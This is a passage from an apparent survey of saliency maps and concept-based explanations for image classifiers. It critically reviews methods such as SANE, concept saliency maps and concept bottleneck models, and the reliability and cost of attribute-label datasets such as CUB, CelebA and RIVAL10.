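At 25%, the networks' accuracy on the clean and watermarked sets still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. The gap reached 50 points when every zebra in training had a watermark, because the network had learned only the watermark and called every clean picture a horse. A shortcut can therefore show up in the saliency ranks well before it greatly reduces accuracy. The range is realistic, since Hinns and Martens cite a well-known case in which about 20% of the horse pictures in a benchmark had a watermark.

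The networks trained with 0% and 10% serve as a control. On the same test pictures, the watermark ranked at or near the bottom for these networks, so its high scores at larger proportions were not merely because text stands out. The exact threshold of 15% is less reliable, because it seems to come from one network per proportion. More importantly, Hinns and Martens had put "watermark" on the list of regions to look for. An analyst who did not suspect a watermark would not have listed it, so the results would have had no row for it.

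Hinns and Martens also used the Biased Action Recognition dataset, which has six actions. Its training pictures show each action in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or fishing on water, while its test pictures show other settings. They trained one network on the training pictures and another on a mixture that included some test pictures. The person should matter more to the second network, and the average rank of "person" improved from 2.25 to 1.91 for climbing, from 4.21 to 3.88 for diving and from 4.32 to 3.87 for fishing. This is weaker evidence than the watermark experiment, because the changes are all less than half a place and have no margins of error. Hinns and Martens also give no accuracies for the two networks, so nothing independent confirms that the second one relied less on the setting.

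The results depend heavily on the segmenter. Hinns and Martens used one that outlines whatever a text prompt names, and they prompted it with lists that ChatGPT drafted and they edited. The segmenter can miss a region, mislabel it or outline a whole object instead of its parts. These errors can also make the saliency methods look more consistent than they are. In pictures of Chihuahuas, the segmenter found eyes in 99 pictures and claws in one. All six saliency methods tested ranked the eyes first and the claws last, but absolute aggregation ranks a rarely detected region at the bottom whatever the saliency map looks like.

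### Reading attributes from channels

A class activation map loses information when it adds the channels together. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, work out which attributes each channel (they call it a filter) responds to before that sum. They need only image-level labels, which they took from captions.

Their pictures come from the same collection of 200 bird species that Koh and colleagues used, and each has five captions. Software extracted pairs of an adjective and a noun, such as "red crown", and found 9,649 of them. For attribute $t$ and channel $k$, the strength of the association is

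$$P(t \mid k) \propto P(t) \sum_{x \,:\, t \in x} \hat a_k(x),$$

where $\hat a_k(x)$ is the channel's average value over picture $x$, after normalisation, and the sum covers the pictures whose captions mention $t$. An attribute scores highly if the pictures that mention it tend to activate the channel. The factor $P(t)$ gives more weight to informative phrases, so that "orange beak" counts for more than "small bird".

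To explain why the network assigned picture $x$ to class $c$, Guo and colleagues weight the channels by their part in the decision:

$$P(t \mid x, c) = \sum_k P(t \mid k)\,\hat r_k, \qquad r_k = w_k^c\, a_k(x).$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for class $c$, and $\hat r_k$ is the normalised $r_k$. Apart from a constant factor, $r_k$ is the channel's contribution to the class score. The five attributes with the highest values go into a template sentence. For an eared grebe, the reasons were a black crown, a long neck, a black head, a red eye and a white throat.

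This helps with the beak example, where the heat map is the same however the contribution is split between a yellow channel and a curve channel. Suppose the yellow channel has an association of 0.8 with "yellow beak" and 0.1 with "curved beak", and the curve channel has the reverse. If the channels contribute equally, both attributes score 0.45. If only the yellow channel contributes, "yellow beak" scores 0.8 and "curved beak" scores 0.1.

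The contributions $r_k$ are exact for this type of network, but the names are less certain because they are inferred from which attributes and activations occur together. When a channel fires on a bird's head, every phrase in the caption gets equal credit, including "grey wings". Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the rest of the dataset to correct it, since other pictures will show the head without the grey wings. However, a dataset of species may lack some of these pictures, because certain colours nearly always occur together. Part outlines would restrict the credit to the right place, though Guo and colleagues chose not to use them because outlines require more human annotation.

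Channels can also respond to more than one attribute. Guo and colleagues give the example of a channel that detects both "blue head" and "black head". If another channel that detects only "blue head" is also active, the sum is correctly higher for "blue head". They say that "black head" becomes more likely if the second channel is inactive, but their formula doesn't seem to produce this result, because an inactive channel adds nothing to the sum and so cannot lower the score for "blue head".

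To check the associations, they drew a heat map for each of 50 common attributes by summing the channels, weighted by $P(t \mid k)$. They then measured how often the map's peak fell near the body part the attribute describes.

| Weights | Within 10% of object size | Within 20% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random location | 3.1% | 12.6% | 28.3% |
| Same weights for every attribute | 8.5% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
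| Learned weights | 12.2% | 38.7% | 60.9% |

The learned weights help, but a fair part of the score comes from finding the bird. The test also checks only the body part named in the attribute, so a map for "red crown" passes if it peaks on the crown, even if the channels behind it don't respond to red.

The sentences matched the captions only loosely. Of the 50 attributes, they included 30.9% of those the captions mentioned. The limit of five attributes per sentence partly explains this, and captions also leave out true attributes.

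Guo and colleagues suggest using the sentences to diagnose mistakes. In one case, the network mistook a poor-quality photograph of a seaside sparrow for a blue grosbeak, and the sentence cited a blue crown and a blue head. They concluded that the image quality had activated the channels for blue. A heat map over the head would not have suggested this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis because they did not change the picture's colours to see whether the prediction changed.

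### Starting from the attribute

In *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models*, Brocki and Chung (2019) instead start with an attribute that the user picks and draw a saliency map for it. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (400 in this case) and learns to rebuild the image from them. The training data was CelebA, a set of about 200,000 face photographs with image-level labels for 40 attributes, such as "smiling" and "wearing hat".

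The method takes the average list of numbers for pictures with the attribute and subtracts the average for pictures without it:

$$z_c = \frac{1}{n^+}\sum_{x \in X^+} z(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n^-}\sum_{x \in X^-} z(x).$$

This concept activation vector, $z_c$, comes from averaging instead of training a classifier. A picture's concept score is the dot product $S = z_c \cdot z(x)$, which is high when the picture's vector $z(x)$ points in the direction of the attribute. The map is the gradient of $S$ with respect to each pixel, so it highlights the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

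An autoencoder does not predict a class, so its concept saliency map can show where the network detects evidence of a hat but not whether the hat influenced a decision. Explaining a classifier's decision would require comparing the map with the classifier's own saliency map, as SANE does with its attribute maps, or measuring how the class score depends on the concept direction, as TCAV does.

Brocki and Chung judged their maps by eye and found that they showed eyebrows and hats clearly. For "smiling", one way of computing the gradient highlighted the mouth and chin, and another highlighted the teeth and cheeks. The method failed for some attributes. "Attractive" and "young" are subjective, and faces with the same label may share no visual feature. People also disagree about how oval a face must be to count as an "oval face". "Heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" occur together so often that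 their vectors are hard to separate.

The maps missed dark attributes for a different reason. A map for "eyeglasses" highlighted the area around the glasses but not the glasses themselves. Brocki and Chung pasted blue squares into some pictures and black squares into others. The concept score detected both kinds, but the map highlighted only the blue ones, so the gradient calculation caused the failure.

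They reported the cause in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020). The method they had used finishes by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. Black has the value 0, so a black pixel gets zero importance even when the classifier relies on it. They confirmed this with a classifier that recognised black squares with 99.8% accuracy. The method gave every pixel inside the squares an importance of exactly zero. Removing the multiplication fixed the problem. Rescaling the pixel values does not, because it only changes which colour has the value 0. With the range often used for ImageNet, that colour is a middle grey, so the method works less well on pictures of great grey owls.

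Other saliency methods also multiply by the input, so a low value in their maps may reflect a region's colour and not its importance. Hinns and Martens used one of these methods for their watermarks. A watermark might have ranked low in their tables because of its colour, even if the network depended on it.

### Does the direction stand for the concept?

The trouble with lipstick and makeup is part of a wider problem, which is that a concept direction can come from things that merely accompany the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far this can go, using ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For each object, they trained a linear detector on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected pictures in which the detector wrongly found a horse, and trained a second detector with those pictures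 labelled as containing horses.

The second kind of detector was trained without any examples of its object, but it still classified 74% of new pictures correctly, averaged over all the objects. The ordinary kind classified 81% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. So a detector can seem accurate largely because it recognises typical surroundings, such as a pasture.

They also compared directions that come from averaging, as in concept saliency maps, with directions that they trained to match region masks.

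| Direction | Accuracy | Accuracy with a random background | Evidence inside the object's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Trained on region masks | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |

The last column gives the share of the positive evidence that lies inside the object's outline. These values mean little without the objects' sizes, because an evenly spread map would score whatever share of the picture the object fills. Random backgrounds also produce odd pictures, which may confuse ResNet50 itself. Comparing the rows is more informative, since all three directions were tested on the same pictures. Directions learned from image-level labels did well on ordinary pictures but barely better than chance once the background changed. Those learned from region masks depended less on the background but were much less accurate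 on ordinary pictures.

More image-level labels might not help a method that averages. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that its accuracy stayed flat as they added training pictures. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one without grass barely changes the average.

ConEx, a method by Elisha and colleagues, tries to keep the background out by averaging over cut-out regions instead of whole pictures. A segmenter that follows text prompts cuts out these regions, so ConEx needs no human labels. For each concept, ConEx multiplies a map of where the concept appears by a map of what contributed to the class, so only places high on both stand out. It then weights the concept by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is blacked out.

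On ImageNet with ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 on insertion and 8.5 on deletion, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. In a separate comparison, Elisha and colleagues replaced ConEx's concept vectors with ones made from whole pictures, as in the older method Visual-TCAV. The insertion score fell from 59.2 to 57.0, which is consistent with background contaminating the vectors, although the older method may also differ in other ways.

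Elisha and colleagues also showed 58 people a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it belonged to. People chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% with an older method that finds concepts by clustering. The concepts are evidently easier to recognise, but the task did not test what the classifier had used. Blacking out a beak doesn't show that either, because if the concept is "yellow beak", its weight will include the effect of the beak's shape.

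Another option is to build a classifier that computes each region's contribution as part of its score, so the contributions don't have to be estimated afterwards. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses a classifier whose class score is the sum of a constant and a separate term for each region. These terms can reveal that the classifier relies on snow instead of the animal, provided the two fall into different regions.

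### Attributes that share one region

Adding up saliency by region requires each attribute to have its own region, but some attributes cover the whole object. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) released RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including birds, frogs and trucks. Paid workers marked which of 18 attributes each photograph shows and outlined where each one appears. For seven of the attributes ("metallic", "hairy", "wet", "tall", "long", "rectangular" and "patterned"), the mask is the outline of the whole object.

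If a zebra is both hairy and patterned, the masks for the two attributes contain the same pixels, so their mean saliency is the same for any saliency map and any network. Any other score that depends only on a mask and a saliency map also gives both attributes the same value. More careful outlining would not help, because the hair and the pattern cover the same animal.

The other eleven attributes are "beak", "colored-eyes", "ears", "floppy-ears", "horns", "long-snout", "mane", "tail", "text", "wheels" and "wings". Nearly all are parts, some with a quality attached. Those with a quality are still ambiguous, though less so. High saliency on a dog's floppy ears shows that the ears mattered, but the network might have responded the same way to upright ones.

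Channels may help, since two channels can respond differently to the same place. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues used their masks to find, for each attribute, the channel in the last layer of a ResNet50 whose Grad-CAM map best overlapped the attribute's mask on the ten pictures that activated the channel most. Within a single class, the match carried over to new pictures. For example, the channel they picked for floppy ears in dogs usually highlighted the ears of other dogs too.

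When they repeated the search across all classes, the maps still looked reasonable, but the channels were about as active in pictures without the attribute as in pictures with it. A channel can therefore highlight the right place without detecting the attribute. Guo and colleagues combine many channels, so this doesn't refute their method, but it does weaken the test they relied on, which checked only whether a map peaked on the right part of the bird.

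Moayeri and colleagues also compared saliency maps with a direct measure of what networks depend on. They added random noise either to the object or to the background and recorded the accuracy in each case, $a_{fg}$ and $a_{bg}$. With $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

RFS is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. A network that scores 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background has an RFS of 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy, which makes robust and fragile networks comparable. RFS varied widely between networks and was lowest for ResNets trained on deliberately misleading inputs. For ships and birds, many networks lost more accuracy from noise on the background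 than from noise on the object. Yet the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the objects was similar for most networks, so these maps may miss differences even in how much a network depends on the object as a whole.

Finally, Moayeri and colleagues painted individual attributes grey to see whether accuracy fell. For most combinations of attribute and network, it fell by less than one percentage point. The largest average drop, about 3.5 points, was in ResNets trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions. They concluded that attributes people find informative are not very important to these classifiers.

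That conclusion seems too strong. The ten classes are very different from one another, and each picture shows about four of the attributes on average, so a truck without wheels is still easy to recognise. A beak-shaped grey patch also preserves the beak's outline. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so a large loss of confidence could go unnoticed. The networks date from 2022 or earlier, and Moayeri and colleagues say they cannot predict the outcome for a harder task.

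The experiment also left out the seven attributes that cover the whole object, because painting them grey would have erased the object. These attributes include the textures and patterns for which a heat map is most ambiguous.

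## Which attribute labels exist, and why do most datasets lack them?

The ideal dataset for the methods described so far would have attributes suited to the task, a yes-or-no label for every attribute in every image, and an outline of the region where each present attribute appears. RIVAL10 comes close, but it covers only ten classes and 18 attributes.

Suppose a dataset has $N$ images and a vocabulary of $A$ attributes, and write $a_{ij} = 1$ if image $i$ shows attribute $j$ and $a_{ij} = 0$ if it doesn't. A complete set of labels then needs

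$$N \times A \ \text{ yes-or-no answers} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \ \text{ region masks.}$$

In practice, labellers also need a third answer, because a branch may hide a bird's head and leave the colour of its crown unknown. Koh and colleagues used bird photographs from a dataset called CUB-200-2011, or CUB, whose labellers gave each answer a certainty from 1 ("not observable") to 4 ("definitely") (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*).

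### The main labelled datasets

No widely used dataset has complete labels for a broad range of images. The table compares some of the main datasets. The counts for PACO-LVIS and Pascal-Part are for the filtered versions in Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*. The full datasets are larger.

| Dataset | Images | Attributes | What each label describes | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
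| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 birds | 312 | one image | points on 15 body parts |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 animals | 85 | a whole class | none |
| Polyvore Outfits | 365,054 fashion items | 205 | one image, based on its text | none |
| CelebA | about 200,000 faces | 40 | one image | masks of face parts, for some images |
| Visual Genome | over 100,000 scenes | no fixed list, colours most common | one object | boxes around objects |
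| PACO-LVIS | 17,689 cropped objects | 133 parts | one object, with some answers unknown | part masks |
| Pascal-Part | 11,626 cropped objects | 34 parts | one object | part masks |
| MonuMAI | 1,514 building facades | 15 architectural elements | one image | boxes drawn by experts |
| RIVAL10 | 26,484 objects and animals | 18 | one image | attribute masks |

Detailed outlines are mostly available for parts, which have edges that a labeller can trace. PACO (Parts and Attributes of Common Objects) also has labels for other attributes, but Yan and colleagues used only its parts.

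CUB is the most detailed of the older datasets. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected photographs of 200 species from Flickr and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. For each photograph, a worker answered 28 questions, such as the colour of the belly, which had 15 possible answers. Together, the options add up to 312 yes-or-no attributes. Five workers also marked the positions of 15 body parts, and the dataset records the median position for each part.

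These points are enough to locate many of the attributes without drawing anything else. Yan and colleagues matched "wing colour" to the wings and "underparts colour" to the belly, breast and throat. They then placed a square on each point, sized in proportion to the bird. For a bird 300 pixels long, the square is 36 pixels wide for an eye and 96 for a wing. This gave rough regions for 278 of the 312 attributes. The other 34 describe the whole bird, such as its size, shape or main colour.

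They did something similar for CelebA, using an outline of the lips for "wearing lipstick" and an outline of the hair for hair colours. Such regions are easy to produce, but they show where the evidence should be, not where a labeller saw it. The wing's colour and pattern also share a region, as do attributes of a whole object in RIVAL10.

### No labels, or labels only for classes

Many image datasets have only class labels, so they can't be used to train SANE's attribute predictor or an ordinary concept bottleneck model, both of which need attribute labels. TCAV is less affected because it needs only a small set of example pictures for each concept, and these can come from outside the dataset. Plummer and colleagues recognised that SANE would face this problem, as well as the milder problem of datasets whose labels omit many visible attributes.

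Labelling classes takes far less work than labelling images. Animals with Attributes 2 needs 4,250 values to cover 85 attributes for 50 kinds of animal, whereas labelling every photograph separately would require about 3.2 million. For Flower102 and Food101, two other datasets that Yan and colleagues used, each class has a list of about 13 concepts, and every picture of a class gets the whole list.

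Concept bottleneck models usually use a class-level version of CUB, even though the dataset has labels for each image. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Koh and colleagues made this version by taking a majority vote on each attribute across a species' photographs and giving the result to all of them. They then dropped the attributes that applied to too few species, which left 112 of the 312. The vote was meant to reduce noise, but it also removes real variation within a species. If 25 of a species' 60 photographs show males with a red crown, the vote sets "red crown" to "no" for all 60.

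Class-level labels therefore rule out comparing pictures of the same class with and without an attribute, which is why the attribute-swapping test by Plummer and colleagues had to replace one species with another. They also cause a problem for concept activation vectors. If zebras and tigers are the only classes labelled "striped", a direction meant to separate striped from unstriped pictures may instead separate those two species from the rest. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a concept bottleneck model can get every class-level label right by recognising the species and outputting its listed attributes, without detecting any of them in the picture.

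This gap is arguably the most harmful for anyone who wants to know whether a model used colour or shape, because finding out requires pictures in which only one of them varies. Adding outlines to class-level labels would not provide such pictures.

### Labels without a location

Wah and colleagues noted in 2011 that most attribute datasets did not include locations. They called this an obstacle because many attributes belong to a particular part, such as a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. Without regions, an analyst cannot average a saliency map over named parts, as Segment Attribution Tables do, or train a concept direction on region masks. An automatic segmenter can supply the regions, but its mistakes then become part of the explanation. Methods that work with whole images can run without regions, but they may learn an attribute from the wrong place in the image.

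Yan and colleagues measured how much difference regions can make. They built a concept bottleneck model that computes a map for each concept and averages it to get the concept's score. They trained one version on concept labels, class labels and regions, and another without the regions. On CUB, a square around the peak of each concept's map contained the right body part 98.4% of the time for the version trained with regions and 17.8% for the version trained without them. The two versions predicted concepts about equally well, with mean average precision of 32.0 and 32.8. Good concept labels therefore do not ensure that a model's maps highlight the right place, and measuring only concept prediction would not have revealed the difference.

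The size of the gap should be interpreted with caution. The square was 90 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 image, about 16% of the area, so 17.8% is hardly better than placing the square at random. Other models did better without regions, including an older type of concept bottleneck model that reached 56.2%, which suggests that the 17.8% is partly a weakness of this particular design. It is also unsurprising that a model trained on locations does well on a location test. Still, 56.2% was the best result on CUB among the twelve earlier models in the comparison, so even the best of them failed nearly half of its checks with such a large square.

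### Missing answers that look like "no"

Some datasets, such as Polyvore Outfits, list a few attributes that are present and leave the others blank. SANE treats every blank as a "no", so training on a lace dress whose description doesn't mention lace makes the predictor less confident about lace that is present. Guo and colleagues' method, which finds the attributes associated with each channel, is less affected by missing labels because it adds up evidence from captions that mention the attribute. But it will still underrate attributes that people rarely write down.

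PACO-LVIS avoids this confusion by recording three states. Labellers have confirmed that a part is present, confirmed that it is absent, or not checked. Yan and colleagues use this information by giving each answer a second number, $v_{ij}$, which is 1 if somebody checked and 0 otherwise. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the model's error on attribute $j$ in image $i$, the training loss is, apart from some weighting for rare concepts,

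$$L = \frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}.$$

An unchecked attribute contributes nothing, so the model isn't penalised for predicting lace where nobody checked for it. The formula requires $v_{ij}$, which Polyvore's labels don't include.

A model can tolerate many missing labels if the missing ones are marked. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an experiment that randomly removed half of CUB's concept labels from the training data. The five models it compared still identified between 66.5% and 70.8% of the birds correctly. This is encouraging for datasets like PACO-LVIS, but less so for Polyvore, because people who describe clothes don't leave out words at random. They may omit attributes that are obvious from the picture, which are often the ones a saliency map highlights.

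The ambiguity can also affect the explanation. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on concept bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) observe that a concept score of zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or an unknown answer. A user who sees a zero for "outdoors" cannot tell whether the model classified the scene as indoors or had no evidence either way.

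### The wrong vocabulary

A dataset can have many labels but lack the ones a task needs. In *The Focus-Aspect-Polarity Model for Predicting Subjective Noun Attributes in Images*, Karayil, Blandfort and colleagues (2018) wanted to predict how people would describe something in a photograph, for example as an "old man" or a "sleepy dog". They examined several existing datasets, but none were suitable. Visual Genome has a huge number of labels, but the most common are colours. aPascal and aYahoo list objective features such as eyes and noses. The SUN Attribute Dataset includes "scary" and "stressful", but applies them only to whole scenes.

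They therefore built their own dataset from Flickr photographs that users had tagged with an adjective and a noun. They grouped the adjectives into six opposing pairs, such as young and old or happy and sad, and kept a combination of noun and pair only if each side had at least 100 pictures. They then checked by hand that the pictures matched their tags, which removed almost half of the material. The final dataset has 67,818 images, 13 nouns and six pairs. Only 30 of the 78 possible combinations have any pictures. Some of the missing combinations make no sense, such as a happy hotel, but small and large dogs are missing too. Each image is labeled for just one pair, so a dog labeled sleepy has no label for young or old.

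The tags were free, so this is about as cheap as human labelling gets, but the result is still far from complete. It also covers only one kind of question, so someone who needs to explain a classifier of skin lesions or satellite images would have to collect new labels.

Attribute labels borrowed from another dataset may belong to images the model was trained on. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some CUB photographs are also in ImageNet, so an analyst who uses CUB to test explanations of an ImageNet model may be using some of the model's training images.

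### Images times attributes

Labeling CUB's 11,788 images for 312 attributes takes about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers. Labeling ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for the same attributes would take about 400 million. Polyvore Outfits would need about 75 million for its 205 attributes, which helps to explain why its labels come from text.

Good question design reduces the work considerably, because a worker who chooses "blue" for the belly has also answered "no" for the colours they didn't choose. CUB's 28 questions per image still come to about 330,000 in total, and the same questionnaire for ImageNet would require about 36 million.

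Suppose that each question takes five seconds and an hour of work costs $10. These are guesses, chosen only to show the scale.

| | CUB | ImageNet training images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 3.7 million | 400 million |
| Questions | 330,000 | 36 million |
| Hours, at five seconds a question | 460 | 50,000 |
| Cost, at $10 an hour | $4,600 | $500,000 |

This assumes one worker per question, which is how Wah and colleagues collected CUB's attribute labels. Asking five workers, as they did for the body parts, would raise the cost for ImageNet to $2.5 million.

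Recording locations adds much more work. Having five workers mark 15 parts in every CUB photograph produces about 884,000 marks, more than two and a half times the number of attribute questions. Drawing outlines would take longer than marking points. In the CUB test set, Yan and colleagues counted 152,125 cases in which a photograph showed an attribute and the matching body part was visible, or about 26 per photograph. At that rate, outlining each case separately would require about 310,000 outlines for all of CUB and 34 million for ImageNet. Using one outline per part for all of that part's attributes would reduce the CUB total to at most 177,000.

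If these guesses are right, a large company could afford the attribute questions, so price alone doesn't explain why such labels are so rare. But the calculation assumes that one list of questions suits every image. CUB's list works because all birds have the same basic parts, while ImageNet's thousand classes include trucks, which have no belly or crown. A list that covered every class would be much longer, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one image.

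### Other reasons for the shortage

Most image datasets were made to record something other than attributes. Vasileva, Plummer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Type-Aware Embeddings for Fashion Compatibility*, created Polyvore Outfits to study which clothes go together. They collected 68,306 outfits that users had put together on a fashion website, along with each item's type, title and description. Their task required nothing more, and their account of the dataset mentions no attribute labels. The 205 attributes were added later. The attributes in aPascal were also added to existing images. According to the dataset's web page, UIUC's *Describing Objects by Their Attributes*, the images come from PASCAL VOC 2008 and the attribute labels are a separate download.

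Adding labels to an existing dataset is difficult because its makers chose the images for a different purpose. A collection of product photographs may contain few examples of an attribute that matters, or show it only together with another one. If all the lace dresses are white, for example, labelling them cannot separate "lace" from "white".

Some attributes also need experts to label them. Almost anyone can say whether a bird's crown is red, but recognising a bone spur in an x-ray takes medical training. Even for buildings, MonuMAI relied on experts to mark its 15 architectural elements, and it has only 1,514 photographs. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) note in *Concepts Worth Having* that expert labels are often unavailable and expensive, which restricts ordinary concept bottleneck models to a few tasks. Experts' time is most valuable in medicine, where a wrong explanation could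 also do the most harm.

The hardest problem is choosing the vocabulary. Knab and colleagues point out that the complete set of relevant concepts is rarely known in advance. Wah and colleagues took CUB's attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The tool is a sensible source of features that birdwatchers use, but a network may use the branch the bird is sitting on. A longer list is more likely to include the right attribute, but it costs more to label and, as Knab and colleagues add, makes the explanations harder for people to inspect.

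Even an expert's list of attributes can omit features that affect a model's output. A dermatologist asked for the attributes of a skin lesion would probably mention its colour, border and symmetry, but not the ink that Pfau and colleagues investigated.

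## How far can the existing labels be trusted?

CUB has two sets of labels for the same photographs. The original labels record what one online worker saw in each image, while the class-level labels by Koh and colleagues give every image of a species the same list of attributes. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets, then tested what concept bottleneck models learn from them. The results also matter for saliency maps, because SANE and similar methods learn their attributes from these kinds of labels.

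### One worker's answer or a majority vote

Koh and colleagues had good reason to replace the original labels, because the workers were not bird experts and many of the 312 attributes are easy to confuse. One worker may call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown. Voting removes much of this noise. After the vote, they kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had. They acknowledged that the voted labels are wrong for some images, because a part may be hidden and birds of one species differ by sex and age.

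Saralajew and colleagues found that the worker's answer matched the class-level label for about 82% of all image-attribute pairs. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, got 82.5% in a separate check. This level of agreement makes the labels look more reliable than they are. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of "yes" to "no" labels at about one to nine, so a worker who answered "no" to everything might have matched the class-level labels just as often.

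Hidden body parts cause some of the conflicts. The class-level label lists black legs for a species even when the bird in the photograph is sitting on them, and agreement is lower for attributes of the wings and tail, which are often out of view. The vote causes other conflicts because it removes any attribute that appears in only a minority of a species' photographs. The workers also made mistakes, and in one example from the audit, a worker described a bird's body and tail although only its head is visible.

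When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers that workers had marked "definitely", about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84% or so. This suggests that unsure workers were not the main problem.

In 64% to 65% of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent. Class-level "yes" labels are involved in fewer conflicts, but there are also far fewer of them, so this doesn't show that they are more reliable. For 17 attributes, Bader and colleagues found that the worker agreed with a class-level "yes" only 57.5% of the time. So if a saliency map highlights a wing and the species' list includes "black wing", the chance that the worker also saw a black wing may be little better than even. Taking the attribute from the class-level list therefore risks explaining a prediction with something the picture doesn't show.

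Image-level labels avoid that mistake, but each depends on one person's judgement. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), 89 people relabelled photographs from CUB's test set. Each answered all 28 questions for two photographs and could divide probability among several answers. Answers for the same photograph varied a lot between people, especially for wing shape and wing pattern. The researchers favoured photographs that models tend to get wrong, so ordinary ones may be easier to label. The original CUB dataset doesn't record who gave which answer, so it is hard to find and discount careless workers.

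Face labels have similar problems. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label faces for CelebA's 40 attributes. They reached 95% consistency on only 12. Their consistency was essentially random for "high cheekbones", "pointed nose" and "oval face", which supports Brocki and Chung's explanation of why their concept saliency maps failed for oval faces. CelebA also contains 5,068 duplicate face appearances, of which 10 to 860 have contradictory labels, depending on the attribute.

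Labels can be wrong even when the attribute is clear. The two people agreed more than 95% of the time about beards, yet Wu and colleagues estimated that as many as 40% of the CelebA labels that indicate a beard are wrong. Error rates can also differ between "yes" and "no" labels. For "mouth slightly open", about 20% of the "yes" labels are wrong, compared with only about 2% of the "no" labels. A concept direction for an open mouth, if computed from these labels, would therefore include many closed mouths in its average.

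### A perfect score without seeing the attributes

A model can match every class-level label just by recognising the species, even if the photograph shows only the head. Koh and colleagues' best model got 96.9% of the attributes right. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model relying on the evidence in each image would match only about 82% of the class-level labels, so scores far above that must come partly from recognising the species.

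The exact limit is less certain than this suggests, because the argument assumes the workers' answers are correct. Voting corrects random mistakes in the class-level labels, so a careful observer might agree with them more often than the workers did. Models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on image-level labels matched about 84% of the class-level labels, slightly more than the training labels themselves do. The models may have averaged out the workers' errors or also learned to recognise species. Still, it seems unlikely that any model could reach 97% from visible evidence alone when so many parts are hidden.

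Bader and colleagues tested the suspicion more directly. They used an image generator to make 38,400 pictures of birds from 33 species, each with one attribute that does not fit its species' list, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Volunteers identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. A standard concept bottleneck model that got 96.7% of the attributes right on real photographs detected the new one only 40.8% of the time. About half the time, it still reported the attribute that the new one had replaced.

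The best of the ten models tested reached 45.7%. Training on image-level labels did not help, since the same standard design then detected 32.8%. Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer attributes from the species. Generated pictures might also cause errors for other reasons, but those wouldn't obviously lead a model to predict a blue crown on a blue jay whose crown is yellow.

High accuracy on class-level labels is therefore poor evidence that an attribute predictor detects the attributes. This applies to the animal version of SANE, where every picture of a species also has the same labels. Plummer and colleagues tested on kinds of animal left out of training, so the predictor could not simply recognise each animal and look up its attributes. But it could still guess them from the animal's general resemblance to a familiar one.

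### How well the attributes identify a species

Saralajew and colleagues also trained three kinds of classifier to predict species from the workers' answers for the 112 attributes, without any images. The best, a small neural network, predicted the right species for 37.5% of the test photographs. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but published concept models exceed 70%.

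The audit treats 37.5% as the middle of a rough range, not as a ceiling. The workers' answers contain errors, and a classifier might identify more birds with cleaner labels. Yes-or-no answers also omit detail that a model could legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. The standard split leaves only about 24 training photographs per species, which may be too few to learn 200 species from noisy answers. Keeping only the "definitely" answers lowered the best result among the three classifiers to well below 37.5%, because it removed useful information along with the noise.

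The gap between 37.5% and 70% suggests that a good bird classifier uses much more information than these 112 answers express, though it doesn't measure cheating. Even if a method correctly matches a highlighted belly to "yellow belly", the label may cover only a small part of what the classifier used from that region.

Some of the additional information is missing from the scores that a user can read. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a variant of the concept bottleneck model that represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score. The CEM in the audit, trained on class-level labels, identified 76.9% of the birds, but a classifier given only its concept scores identified 69.7%. With image-level labels, the difference was larger, at 67.5% against 52.2%.

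### Local patches and the bird's head

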